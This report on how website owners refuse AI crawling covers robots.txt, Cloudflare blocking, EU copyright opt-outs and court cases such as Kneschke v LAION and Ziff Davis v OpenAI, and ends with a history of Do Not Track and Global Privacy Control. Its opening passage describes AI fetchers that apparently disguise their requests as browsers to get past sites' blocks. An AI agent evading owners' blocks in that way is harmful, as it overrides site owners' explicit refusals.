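The two replies answer different parts of the accusation. If the second is right, the test with new web addresses proves little, because Cloudflare's staff were users asking about particular sites. But it does not explain why the requests would need to be disguised. A site that blocks Perplexity-User has refused user-requested visits too, and getting past the block under another name would defeat the owner's choice, whatever one thinks of robots.txt. Whether Perplexity did this depends on whether the disguised requests were its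 own. Cloudflare relied on its own traffic analysis, which outsiders could not repeat, and it sells the protection that such a finding makes attractive. Perplexity's explanation relied on its own account of how much it used BrowserBase.

The labelled addresses that Chen and colleagues used a year later would have helped settle the question, because they let a researcher connect a disguised request to the service that sent it. Their results for xAI were much the same, with requests that gave a browser's name and came from a great many addresses.

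### From requests to blocks

Site owners who doubt that crawlers will obey robots.txt can block them. Cloudflare receives each request before the website does, compares the sender's declared name, address and behavior with those of known bots, and returns an error if the owner has chosen to block that bot. In December 2024 it released a tool, described in PPC Land's *Blocking AI crawlers doesn't stop citations*, that turns a site's robots.txt rules into firewall rules that enforce them.

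*Somesite I Used to Crawl* estimates that about 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites actively blocked AI crawlers, while about 11% restricted them in robots.txt. Active blocks don't appear in robots.txt, so studies that only read the file undercount refusals.

Here too, the default setting matters more than the option to change it. In Luo's figures, at least 5.7% of Cloudflare sites had turned on its "Block AI" setting. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owners of new sites whether to block AI crawlers. Since September 15, 2026, it has by default blocked training crawlers and user-requested fetchers, but not search crawlers, on new customers' pages that carry ads, reasoning that the owners want people to see those pages. More than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare, so its defaults can affect many sites.

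Blocking also has weaknesses, because the network can recognise many crawlers only if they identify themselves, and a crawler posing as a person on a home internet connection is hard to tell from a real reader. Cloudflare supports a scheme in which bots sign their requests cryptographically. This exposes bots that falsely use a trusted crawler's name, but it doesn't detect programs that pose as people.

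Crawlers that serve several purposes are a harder problem. Googlebot feeds both Google's search engine and its AI products, so a site that blocks it to avoid training would disappear from search. Under Cloudflare's September rules, customers who block training also block Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot unless they opt out of the change. Cloudflare wants Google, Microsoft and Apple to split these into separate crawlers and is using its customers' sites as leverage.

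Disallowing AI crawlers can also reduce a site's readership. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that disallowed AI crawlers in robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land. Some AI systems can also work from the titles and snippets in search results without visiting the page, so a block on the site does not affect them.

### The search for a common standard

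A site can block a crawler from visiting, but it cannot use a block to allow indexing while forbidding training. Several formats are designed to express that distinction, but most are rarely used. Liu and colleagues found the "noai" page tag on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites in October 2024. The TDM Reservation Protocol, a more detailed format for refusing text and data mining, appeared on between one and 173 domains in each of the five countries Lawenda studied.

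In 2025 the IETF, which had published robots.txt as a standard three years earlier, set up a working group called AI Preferences. The group is developing a common vocabulary for the uses that an owner can allow or refuse, and a way to attach those choices to content, either in robots.txt or in a header that the server sends with each file. Hutiri and colleagues, writing in April 2026, compared the group's unfinished draft with nine other proposals. Like Content Signals, the draft covers search, training and the use of content in AI output, but it can apply to single pages or files as well as whole sites.

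The European Commission asked in December 2025 which formats AI companies should recognise, but had not published a list by October 2026. Content Signals, which one company designed, already made up 81% of the Czech opt-outs that Lawenda found. If the IETF finishes its vocabulary, collectors will have less room to misread a refusal, but they will still be as free to ignore it as they are to ignore robots.txt today, except where a court or statute requires them to comply.

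## When ignoring robots.txt breaks the law

In the European Union, copying a web page for AI training can infringe copyright if the owner has validly opted out, and robots.txt is one of the methods most likely to count as a valid opt-out. In the United States, a federal judge has ruled that ignoring robots.txt does not violate the law against bypassing digital locks. The copying itself may still be unlawful there, but that depends on the fair use test, under which the owner's refusal carries very little weight.

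### The right to refuse in Article 4

Copying a protected work normally requires the copyright holder's permission. The EU's 2019 copyright directive makes two exceptions for text and data mining, which it defines as any automated analysis of digital text and data to find information such as patterns and trends. The broader exception, in Article 4, is open to anyone, including companies.

1. The collector must have lawful access to the work. A page that anyone can open without a login usually satisfies this.
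2. The collector may then copy the work in order to mine it, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires.
3. The exception does not apply if the rightholder has "expressly reserved" this use "in an appropriate manner". For content that is publicly available online, Article 4(3) gives "machine-readable means" as its example.

A valid reservation puts the collector back under the ordinary rule, so it needs the owner's permission or some other exception.

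Article 3 contains the other exception, for research organisations and cultural heritage institutions that mine works for scientific research. Copyright owners cannot opt out of it or, as Lawenda notes, exclude it by contract, whereas a website's terms may exclude the general exception.

Source code is a special case because Article 4 lists the rights in computer programs among those it limits, and Article 3 does not. On that wording, a university that copies code has to rely on Article 4, as a company does, and so has to respect reservations.

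The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has yet to rule on whether training a language model counts as mining. In November 2026 one of its advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave his opinion in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a case that a Hungarian publisher brought over Google's Gemini chatbot (Szpunar, 2026). He considered the questions about training hypothetical, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He discussed them anyway, warning that some of his views were provisional. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he concluded that the mining exception generally allows training. His opinion does not bind the judges. If they agree with him, a valid reservation will be the main legal way to keep a work out of training in the EU.

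Szpunar was less favorable to chatbots that fetch a news article to answer a user's question. Some AI companies no longer consult robots.txt for such visits. In his view, such a chatbot can infringe the publisher's rights if it gets the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original.

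A Munich court limited the exception in another way in November 2025, in a case about song lyrics that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI. According to the headnotes published by Gesetze Bayern (2025), the exception covers copies made while assembling training data, but not the copy that results when a model memorises the lyrics. On this view, owners have a claim if a model memorises their text, even if they never opted out.

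### Kneschke v LAION

The leading case on what makes a reservation valid concerns a dataset that, like The Stack, is public. LAION, a German nonprofit, publishes LAION-5B, a free table of links to 5.85 billion online images with their descriptions, which developers use to train image generators. While compiling it in 2021, LAION downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from an image agency's website to check that the description matched it. A subpage of the website said in ordinary English that visitors were not allowed to use automated programs, among other things. Kneschke sued to stop LAION from copying his picture.

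The Regional Court of Hamburg ruled against him in September 2024. It found that LAION qualified for the research exception, so it did not need to decide whether the agency's reservation was valid, but it discussed the question anyway. LAION had argued at the hearing that a machine-readable opt-out needs a standardised format, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Machine readable or not* (2024). The court was inclined to disagree. The judges thought the meaning of "machine-readable" should depend on the technology available, according to a summary by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *German Regional Court Landgericht of Hamburg paves the way* (2024) reports that they considered the agency's English text good enough because software could by then interpret ordinary sentences.

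Kneschke appealed and lost again on December 10, 2025, but the higher court took the opposite view of the reservation. According to the court's summary, the Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), the judges decided that LAION could in principle rely on the general exception. They attributed the agency's reservation to Kneschke because he had used the agency to market his pictures, but found that the reservation had no effect because it was not machine-readable.

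In the LAION case, the court held that software must be able to interpret a reservation of rights, not just load its text, so that an automated process leaves the content out. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2* calls such a reservation "machine-actionable". The agency's text banned automated programs but did not mention text and data mining, so software would have had to infer that the ban covered it. The court considered whether software available in the second half of 2021 could do this, because LAION made its copy then. Language models were not yet widely available at that time, and *LAION Round 2* expresses doubt that a court would decide the same way on identical facts from 2025.

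Kneschke would have lost even if his reservation had been correctly formatted, because the appeal court held that the research exception also protected LAION. The court treated creating the dataset as research in itself. Companies could use the dataset too, but that made no difference because no private company had a decisive influence over LAION. BigCode might find it harder to show that no company has such influence, since two companies lead it, and it would also have to explain why the research exception covers software.

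The ruling is not final. The Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal on September 3, 2026, and will announce its decision on December 17, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

### What other courts have accepted

Other European courts have considered opt-outs in cases unrelated to AI training, including disputes over a news monitoring service in Amsterdam and a search engine in Budapest. Lawenda and the Kluwer Copyright Blog describe the rulings, which reached different conclusions.

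| Court | Date | Form of the refusal | Did it count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional Court of Hamburg | September 2024 | English sentences on a web page | Yes, in a remark that did not decide the case |
| District Court of Amsterdam | October 2024 | robots.txt naming only certain AI crawlers | No |
| Budapest Court of Appeal | December 2024 | robots.txt | Yes |
| Danish Maritime and Commercial Court | October 2025 | Data policy on a public web page | Yes |
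| Higher Regional Court of Hamburg | December 2025 | The same English sentences as in September 2024 | No, by the standards of 2021 |

The Amsterdam ruling is a concern for many site owners because most refusals in robots.txt list individual crawlers. The court found that a list of AI crawlers did not reserve rights against a news monitoring service that was not on the list. An owner who disallows only GPTBot may likewise have reserved no rights against other companies. A line such as "ai-train=no" avoids this problem.

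Some of the disagreement comes from national legislation. Lawenda compared five countries' versions of Article 4(3) and found that Germany recognizes an online reservation only if it is machine-readable, Poland also requires metadata, and Slovakia does not require any particular form. The law firm Garrigues warns that the rule cannot work at scale across the EU if each country defines an appropriate reservation differently.

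The Hamburg appeal gives some support to the view that an opt-out set by a platform's default counts as the site owner's own, though the question remains open. The judges treated the reservation of rights in the agency's terms as Kneschke's, even though he did not write them. But he had chosen the agency to market his pictures, and a shop owner who rents a website may have no comparable arrangement with her host.

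### The AI Act and its code of practice

If a company ignores a copyright owner's reservation, the owner has to find out, sue and prove that the company copied her work. The EU's AI Act adds oversight by a regulator. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3) of the Copyright Directive. This duty also applies to providers of open-source models, but not to someone who only publishes a dataset.

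In July 2025, the Commission published a code of practice that providers can sign to help show compliance. Its copyright chapter, as quoted in a presentation published by W3C (2025), commits signatories to using crawlers that "read and follow" robots.txt, including later versions of the standard. Signatories also promise to identify and comply with other appropriate machine-readable protocols, which the presentation interprets as an indirect reference to the TDM Reservation Protocol and the IETF's unfinished vocabulary. Without a list of approved protocols from the Commission, the promise about robots.txt is much clearer than the one about other protocols. Signatories must also give rightholders a contact for complaints.

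By August 2025 the signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral, as well as ServiceNow, one of the two companies behind BigCode. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act still applies to both companies, and they have to show compliance in some other way. Lawenda points out that signing does not prove that a company complies with copyright law.

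The code's promises about crawling concern the collection of training data. They would not obviously prevent OpenAI from sending ChatGPT-User to a disallowed page because a customer asked about it. They also barely address companies that download data someone else has already crawled, which is how most users get The Stack.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes, and restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Act's recitals (introductory explanations that guide its interpretation), the duty should apply to any model sold in the EU, wherever the company trained it, and the regulator will not check training data work by work. The Commission could therefore penalise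 a company whose crawlers routinely disregard robots.txt, but a developer could not expect it to investigate what happened to her repository.

### Ziff Davis v. OpenAI

In the United States, the publisher Ziff Davis, which owns IGN, Mashable and CNET, tried to enforce robots.txt through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Section 1201 of the Act forbids circumventing "a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, for example by decrypting an encrypted film. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, copied its articles even though its robots.txt files disallowed the crawler.

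On December 15, 2025, Judge Sidney Stein (2025) dismissed the claim in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* for two reasons. First, he held that robots.txt does not control access. An access control must require visitors to apply information or a process, with the owner's authority, to get in. A password does this, but a crawler can fetch a page without doing anything about robots.txt. Stein compared the file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass". Second, he held that disregarding a request is not circumvention, which requires an action that disables or bypasses the measure, similar to breaking into a computer.

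Ziff Davis then asked to add allegations that OpenAI had encouraged site owners to use robots.txt, found that obeying it hindered its work, and reconfigured GPTBot to bypass it. No court has tested these allegations, and GPTBot obeyed the file when researchers tried the crawler on their own sites. On December 18 Stein refused the request because the new allegations would not help Ziff Davis even if they were true. Although "reputable" operators habitually obey the file, it keeps a crawler out only if the crawler's maker chooses to obey it.

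In a 2007 case about old pages in the Wayback Machine, a Pennsylvania court treated robots.txt as an access control. Stein pointed out that the file in that case did prevent users from seeing the pages. By the same reasoning, a site that has Cloudflare block crawlers according to its robots.txt rules should have a better claim under section 1201 than a site that only publishes the file. A crawler would have to disguise itself to get past the block, which looks much more like circumvention than ignoring the file does.

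Stein also dismissed a claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself, because federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that protect equivalent rights. He cited a 2024 decision that rejected similar claims against GitHub over training on code. Site owners have had some success with state law, as eBay did against Bidder's Edge, but eBay complained about the load on its computers, while Ziff Davis objected to the use of its articles.

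The ruling is narrower than its language suggests. *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, a post on the law professor Eric Goldman's blog, notes that the ruling deals only with section 1201 and so leaves the most important questions about robots.txt open. The ruling did not affect Ziff Davis's main claim, that OpenAI infringed its copyright by training on its articles.

#### Why fair use makes the opt-out matter less

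That claim is likely to depend on fair use, the American rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the work. The owner's objection is not one of these factors. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), the publisher had refused the rap group 2 Live Crew's request to parody the song "Oh, Pretty Woman". The Supreme Court held that the refusal did not count against the group, since a fair use needs no permission.

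An opt-out makes little difference whichever way a court rules on fair use. A company may ignore an owner's refusal if training on the work is fair use, and otherwise it needs permission even from owners who never objected. In 2025, two federal judges in California found that training language models on books was fair use on the facts before them, while a judge in Delaware rejected the defence for a legal search tool trained on a competitor's material.

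A refusal in robots.txt can still matter as evidence. The Nevada court that ruled for Google in 2006 inferred permission partly from Blake Field's failure to use an opt-out he knew about. A company can't make that argument against an owner whose robots.txt file disallows its crawler. If the court finds infringement, the file may also help the owner show that the company knew it lacked permission, which can increase the damages.

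### Does a GitHub issue bind anyone else?

When a developer opens an issue asking for her code to be left out of The Stack, the project complies because it has promised to. Other companies have made no such promise. In the United States, the issue by itself has no more legal force than robots.txt. In the EU, it would bind other companies if it counted as a reservation of rights under Article 4(3). None of the courts discussed above had to consider this kind of request, but their reasoning could support either side.

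The developer can first point out that the directive prescribes no format. According to Lawenda, the Hamburg appeal court called the requirement "technikoffen", open to any technology, and the code of practice leaves rightholders free to use other appropriate means. An issue is public text, and GitHub also provides it to programs as structured data with the name of the account that posted it. If the Danish court could accept a policy on a web page, an issue naming specific repositories seems at least as clear. The Hamburg judges applied the standards of 2021, and a language model can now read thousands of such requests cheaply. Under the AI Act, providers are also expected to use state-of-the-art technologies to identify reservations.

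The main difficulty is that the developer's issue is in someone else's repository, whereas the agency's terms were on the same website as Kneschke's picture. The Amsterdam court required that automated systems be able to detect and process a reservation in practice, and a crawler that copies her code will not encounter the issue.

The wording of an opt-out is also a problem. If a developer asks to be removed from The Stack, another company could reasonably conclude that the developer objects only to that dataset. The Hamburg appeal court was already troubled by terms that banned automated programs without mentioning data mining. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would accept opt-out statements readable only by people when the material is behind access controls, but would require machine-readable ones on the open web, where public repositories are.

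These objections seem decisive for a company that collects code directly from GitHub and has never dealt with BigCode. They are weaker against a company that downloads The Stack, because it takes the code from the project that received the refusal. A court might expect that company to check for removals before training on an old version, particularly if the developer's request mentioned AI training in general. Timing would also matter, because the Hamburg appeal court looked at the reservation in place when LAION downloaded the picture. An issue opened today could therefore affect only copies made later.

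Even a valid reservation may not help a developer who chose a permissive licence. The reservation removes the statutory exception for data mining, but a collector that complies with the licence doesn't need the exception. The reservation would matter if the file had no licence, or if a court held that training without passing on the copyright notice breaches the licence.

A developer would have a stronger case if she put the reservation in her own repository, mentioned text and data mining by name, and used a format that crawlers already check. She can do the first two today, but the third would require either a recognised format for repositories or some control over GitHub's robots.txt.

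## Why Do Not Track was ignored

By the end of 2012, every major browser offered Do Not Track, a setting that sent websites a request not to track the user, and millions of people turned it on. Very few websites acted on the request, and the group writing the Do Not Track standard closed in January 2019.

Most of the tracking that worried people came from companies whose sites they had never chosen to visit. A news page may load an advertisement from an ad network, which can store a cookie in the reader's browser, a small file that the browser sends back whenever it loads something else from the same network. If the network also supplies ads to a travel site and a medical site, it can combine the reader's visits into one profile and use it to choose ads.

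### From a list to a header

By 2009 the large ad networks offered an opt-out, but the opt-out was itself a cookie. Each network had its own, and users who cleared their cookies to protect their privacy deleted their opt-outs too. Christopher Soghoian, a privacy researcher, wrote a browser add-on that kept more than 100 of these opt-out cookies in place. In *The History of the Do Not Track Header* (2011), Soghoian recalls that the security researcher Dan Kaminsky and Mike Shaver of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, both suggested a simpler method. The browser could add a header, a line of information that accompanies a request for a page. In its final form, a request with the header looks like this:

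```
GET /news/today HTTP/1.1
Host: example.com
DNT: 1
```

In the Do Not Track header, a 1 means the user prefers not to be tracked, and a 0 means she allows it. If she has chosen neither, the browser leaves the header out. Otherwise, it sends the header with every request, including requests for embedded ads, so a single setting reaches ad networks the user has never heard of.

The name Do Not Track came from the Do Not Call list, on which Americans register phone numbers that telemarketers must by law leave alone. In 2007 several consumer groups asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, to create a Do Not Track list. Advertisers would have registered the addresses of their tracking servers, and browsers could have downloaded the list and blocked those servers. The FTC never created it. The header kept the name but used no list, and no law required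 websites to obey it.

In July 2009 Soghoian and Sid Stamm built a prototype that sent two headers, one refusing targeted ads and the other refusing tracking altogether. Soghoian wanted both because many companies' opt-outs stopped only the targeting, and he hoped to give each company something it might accept. He presented the idea to advertising firms that month, and none showed interest. Neither ad networks nor browser makers saw a reason to support the headers before the other did.

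Browser makers did not adopt Do Not Track until the FTC supported it. The FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, raised the idea at a Senate hearing in July 2010, and a staff report supported it that December. Microsoft and Mozilla released browsers with the header in March 2011, Apple tested it in Safari that April, and Google added it to Chrome in November 2012.

The advertising industry's main trade body warned that a government mandate for Do Not Track would amount to a government-sponsored ad-blocking program (Tene and Hughes, *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, 2014). The industry seemed more receptive in February 2012, when the Digital Advertising Alliance (DAA), a coalition of advertising trade groups, promised at a White House event on privacy to add browser signals to its own opt-out tools. It expected to finish within nine months (W3C, *Explanatory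 Memorandum for Working Group Decision*, 2013).

### What "tracking" meant

The W3C set up a working group, which first met in September 2011, to specify the header and decide what a website should do on receiving it. The header was easy, since Stamm had put together the first prototype in a few minutes. The website's duties affected how ad companies made money, and the group argued about them for years.

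The disagreement predated the group. At a workshop in April 2011, participants hummed to show which definition of tracking they preferred, and they split fairly evenly between all tracking, tracking for targeted ads only, and something in between. Advertisers already let people opt out of targeted ads, and many wanted Do Not Track to mean little more than that. Privacy advocates wanted it to stop companies from collecting the data. In March 2012 the FTC sided with the advocates on this point and recommended that any system should stop the collection of behavioral data for nearly all purposes.

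Advertising representatives said they needed detailed records of the pages people visited in order to detect fraud, prove they had delivered the ads a client paid for, and satisfy auditors. One said that accounting law required some records to be kept for up to seven years. The two sides also disagreed about when data stops being personal. Shane Wiley of Yahoo considered it enough to replace each user's identifier with a scrambled code. Edward Felten of Princeton and Jonathan Mayer of Stanford replied that the data was still personal as long as someone could match the codes back to people.

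In the summer of 2013 the DAA proposed its own text for Do Not Track. According to the law firm Perkins Coie (2013), the header would have limited how long companies could keep the exact addresses of pages a user had visited, but they could still have recorded that she was interested in travel, for example. To refuse targeted ads, she would have had to use the opt-out cookies. The group's chairs rejected the proposal in July as less protective than the industry's earlier offers.

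Mayer, who had wanted strong rules, resigned soon afterwards, complaining that the group had no clear procedure. Its co-chair, Peter Swire, left in August for a government job. The DAA withdrew on September 17. In its letter, printed in full in AdExchanger's *Ad Industry Consortium Quits ‘Do Not Track’ Group*, it pointed out that after two years the group had not defined tracking or identified the harm it was trying to prevent. Swire replied that he saw no way to reach a standard both sides would support, as Pfeifle reported for an association of privacy professionals. Another advertising group, the Network Advertising Initiative, left later. In *It Is Time to Move On from the W3C “Do Not Track” Process*, it counted barely a dozen remaining participants, down from nearly 70 organizations and experts at the start.

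Those who stayed did finish. The group eventually defined tracking as collecting data about a user's activity "across multiple distinct contexts" and using, keeping or sharing it outside the context it came from. In April 2016 it published a full set of rules for websites as a Candidate Recommendation, the stage at which the W3C invites companies to try a standard out. Doty, West and colleagues (2019), in *Tracking Compliance and Scope*, give the final version:

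- The site a user means to visit may go on collecting data about her visit, but may not share it with companies that the rules bar from collecting it themselves.
- Other companies with content on the page may not link her visit to her activity elsewhere unless she consents.
- Those companies may still keep what they need for security, billing, fixing faults and limiting how often she sees the same ad. They may also keep data that nobody can trace back to her.

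Too few companies adopted these rules for the W3C to take them any further.

### Internet Explorer 10

Microsoft announced on May 31, 2012 that Internet Explorer 10 would send the header by default. Under the plan it confirmed that August, the browser would send it for anyone who accepted the recommended "express" settings when installing Windows 8. The working group had been assuming that the header would be off until a user turned it on, and it formally agreed on that rule in June.

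The objection was that a website could not tell from a default what the user wanted. The final specification, *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019), states that the header protects nobody by itself and that companies will treat it as a person's preference only if they believe that she set it deliberately. Roy Fielding, one of its editors, was also a developer of Apache, a widely used program for running websites. In September 2012 he added a change to Apache that would have discarded the header whenever it came from Internet Explorer 10. The developers disabled his change a month later. By July 2013 the DAA was refusing to honor any signal that a consumer had not set herself.

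This rule treated the two defaults differently. A person who never opened her browser's settings had chosen neither to refuse tracking nor to accept it. The specification let websites interpret her silence as they thought appropriate, subject to the law, and in practice they tracked her without anyone asking advertisers to show that she had deliberately agreed.

Advertisers also had a practical concern, since all versions of Internet Explorer together still had more than half of the desktop browser market in early 2014. According to Tene and Hughes, the industry had been prepared to negotiate because it expected most people to leave the setting alone. It could accept an opt-out that only a minority would use. The makers of a code dataset may likewise find it easy to honor requests while only a few developers send them.

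Microsoft announced in April 2015 that it would stop turning on the Do Not Track header by default. By then, other programs, including some antivirus software, had also been turning it on without asking users. The confusion also affected ad auctions, in which software bids for the chance to show an ad. According to PPC Land, the mobile ad exchange MoPub told bidders that it marked every request as "do not track". Bidders could not tell whether the mark came from a person's choice or the exchange's policy.

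### Who sent the header and who obeyed it

Even when the header was off by default, a sizeable minority of users turned it on. Mozilla's *Do Not Track Gains More Support around the Web* (2012) reported that 8.6% of Firefox's desktop users and 19% of its mobile users sent it in May 2012. Mozilla (2013) reported averages of about 17% in the United States and 11% worldwide.

Later surveys produced higher figures. DuckDuckGo's *The "Do Not Track" Setting Doesn't Stop You from Being Tracked* reports that 23.1% of the 503 American adults the search company surveyed in November 2018 had deliberately enabled the setting on their desktop browsers. The research firm Forrester also found about a quarter. Surveys rely on people to know and remember their settings. A direct count by the publisher Gizmodo Media Group was lower, with the header on for 9% of its visitors, as Kashmir Hill reported in an article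 that the blogger Dissent (2018) excerpted. About 24% of requests to DuckDuckGo carried the header, but people who choose a search engine for its privacy are not typical.

Compliance figures are much vaguer, because nobody kept a register of compliant sites. Gabriel Weinberg, DuckDuckGo's chief executive, told the Senate Judiciary Committee (2019) that "only a handful of sites" respected the request. The AP News Registry, a service that applied the header across 800 news sites, was an early adopter, according to Linux Magazine's *Mozilla's "Do Not Track" Feature Gains Popularity*. Google and Facebook did not honor the request on their own sites, although Google's browser let users send it.

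Even the companies that honored Do Not Track interpreted it differently. Twitter, which began honoring the header in May 2012, treated it as a request not to collect data. Some ad companies treated it like an opt-out cookie, which often stopped only the targeted ads. Twitter stopped honoring it in May 2017, explaining that no industry standard had emerged. Hoyt (2020) reports in *The sad, slow-motion death of Do Not Track* that Reddit had also honored the header, but by July 2020 it said in its privacy policy that it took no action because there was "no accepted standard". Medium and Pinterest were still honoring it then.

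Users had almost no way to tell these companies apart, because a page looks much the same whether or not an ad network is adding the visit to a profile. According to BetaNews' *DuckDuckGo reminds ignorant users that many websites ignore browsers' Do Not Track*, DuckDuckGo found that 77.3% of American adults did not know that large companies such as Google, Facebook and Twitter ignored the setting.

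As a remedy, the working group had designed a way for a website to publish its tracking status at a fixed address, where N meant it did not track and T meant it might. Under the 2016 rules, a site that disregarded the header had to say so and explain why in its privacy policy. But the rules applied only to companies that chose to adopt them, and the tracking status was self-reported.

An earlier W3C standard showed how unreliable such an account might be. P3P, published in 2002, let sites describe their privacy practices in a form that browsers could read, and Internet Explorer used these descriptions to decide which cookies to block. According to Tene and Hughes, thousands of sites posted false descriptions to keep their cookies from being blocked.

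### How it ended

The W3C extended the group's life several times. In 2017 it gave the group a new charter to show that the header could help websites meet European rules on consent to cookies. This did not attract enough companies either, and the group closed on January 17, 2019. Jia (2019), announcing the closure for the W3C, wrote that "adoption has not proceeded". According to the final specification, neither browser makers nor the companies receiving the header had shown signs of planning to support it.

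An early draft of this explanation blamed W3C members for not wanting to implement the standard. Seltzer, who worked for the W3C, suggested instead that too few websites had been willing to adopt it and that browser makers had stopped developing it. Her version is more exact because browsers did send the basic header, but their makers lost interest in the parts that would have shown users a site's reply.

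Apple removed the Do Not Track setting from Safari in March 2019 because it could help trackers with fingerprinting, or recognizing a browser by its particular combination of settings. An uncommon header made its users slightly easier to single out. Browser makers increasingly restricted tracking themselves instead. Apple extended its limits on tracking cookies over the following year, Mozilla added similar protection to Firefox in September 2019, and Microsoft built tracking prevention into the version of Edge released in January 2020. Firefox dropped the header in February 2025 and recommended Global Privacy Control, a newer signal that some US states require businesses to obey.

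### Why companies could ignore it

Privacy advocates often blame the advertising industry's bad faith. Alexander Hanff, an advocate who took part in the group, told Tene and Hughes that the industry's best outcome was no result at all, because companies could keep tracking in the meantime. Mayer thought advertising groups had sent as many people as possible to make agreement difficult. The DAA, its member associations and many of their member companies all attended. The DAA also missed its nine-month target. When it left, nineteen months after the White House event, it was promising to convene a new process to "evaluate" browser signals.

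This record shows reluctance more clearly than deceit. Advertisers had been openly unenthusiastic since 2009, and some participants worried more about competitors than about privacy advocates. Several of the DAA's members stayed in the group after the DAA left. Mayer and Hanff were also describing their opponents' motives. But even a company acting in good faith could see that delay suited it.

The lack of a definition explains less than Twitter and Reddit suggested. Mayer (2011), in *Do Not Track, Meet IETF*, announced a draft standard that included rules for compliance, six months before the W3C group first met. The group's own rules had been available for a year when Twitter stopped honoring the header. If companies had only been waiting for a definition, some should have adopted the group's. The argument over the definition did do damage earlier, while advertisers were still negotiating,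 because it used up the time in which they might have agreed to something. A request to delete a named repository from the next version of a dataset leaves much less to argue about.

Everyone Tene and Hughes interviewed, on both sides, described Microsoft's default as a disaster for the negotiations, and it clearly destroyed trust. But advertisers had rejected the header three years earlier, when it was voluntary for users, and they did not embrace it after Microsoft backed down. Websites can also usually tell which browser sent a request, and Fielding's change would have relied on this. The DAA's members could have started by ignoring the header from Internet Explorer 10 and honoring it from Firefox users who had turned the setting on.

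Every stage of Do Not Track's history fits the explanation that companies ignored it because no law required them to obey. They could stall without penalty, as Tene and Hughes point out. Browser makers engaged seriously after the FTC's December 2010 report, and the DAA made its promise at a White House event, both at times when regulation looked possible. Leibowitz had warned that the government would need to act if the industry could not. But a bill from Senators Jay Rockefeller and Richard Blumenthal stalled in committee in 2013, and a similar one from Senator Josh Hawley had made no progress a year after he introduced it in 2019.

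Robots.txt had no statute behind it either, but search engines lost little by obeying it, and sites could block those that didn't. Ad networks that honored Do Not Track gave up data they used to sell advertising, and most users did not know which networks were tracking them or how to retaliate. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, tried to pressure them with Privacy Badger, a browser add-on that blocks suspected trackers but spares companies that publish a promise to respect the header. Hoyt found that few advertisers had made the promise, probably because too few people used the add-on for its blocking to hurt them.

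## Global Privacy Control, an opt-out signal backed by law

Global Privacy Control (GPC) is a browser signal much like Do Not Track, but California and at least eleven other US states require businesses to obey it. Its developers began work in 2020, the year after the Do Not Track group closed. Comparing the two is close to an experiment on what a legal duty adds to an opt-out.

Websites have responded to GPC far more than they did to Do Not Track, but in large tests a great many still seem to ignore it. Some of the improvement might have come without a law, because GPC is a narrower request than Do Not Track was, and several browsers were already restricting tracking cookies by 2020.

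### What the signal asks for

A browser with GPC turned on adds the line `Sec-GPC: 1` to each request, much as browsers added `DNT: 1` for Do Not Track. The line is an instruction not to sell or share the user's personal information. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) of 2018 defined selling, and voters added a definition of sharing when they amended the act in November 2020. A business sells data when it provides the data to another party for money "or other valuable consideration". It shares data when it provides the data to another company for advertising based on people's activity across different sites, even if nobody pays. The developers of GPC could therefore skip the argument over definitions that had occupied the Do Not Track group for years.

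The site itself may still collect data about the user's visit and choose ads for her based on what she did there. A GPC signal also isn't a request to delete data. A Congressional Research Service memorandum explains these limits. US Senator Wyden attached it to a letter to regulators in ten states (Wyden, 2026). The memorandum is addressed to Christopher Soghoian, who helped build the first Do Not Track prototype and now advises Wyden.

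### California's rules for businesses

California already had a law about Do Not Track, but it only required websites to disclose how they responded to the header, so a site could comply by saying that it ignored the header. The CCPA goes much further for the businesses it covers, which are those that have annual revenue above about $25 million, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing data.

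The state's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, now calls itself CalPrivacy. CalPrivacy's *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (2026) sets out what a business must do when it receives the signal:

1. Stop selling and sharing data connected with that browser or device, including profiles under a pseudonym such as "user1234". If the user is logged in, this extends to all the data in her account.
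2. Do so as soon as feasible, and within 15 business days at most.
3. Notify any company to which it sold or shared her data between receiving the signal and acting on it, and forward her opt-out.
4. Follow the signal even if she earlier agreed to the sale of her data on that site. The business may then ask whether she wants to make an exception.
5. Display whether it has processed the signal, for example with the words "Opt-Out Preference Signal Honored".

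The third duty requires businesses to pass the refusal on to buyers of the data, but only for data sold in that short interval. The fifth gives users confirmation, which Do Not Track never did.

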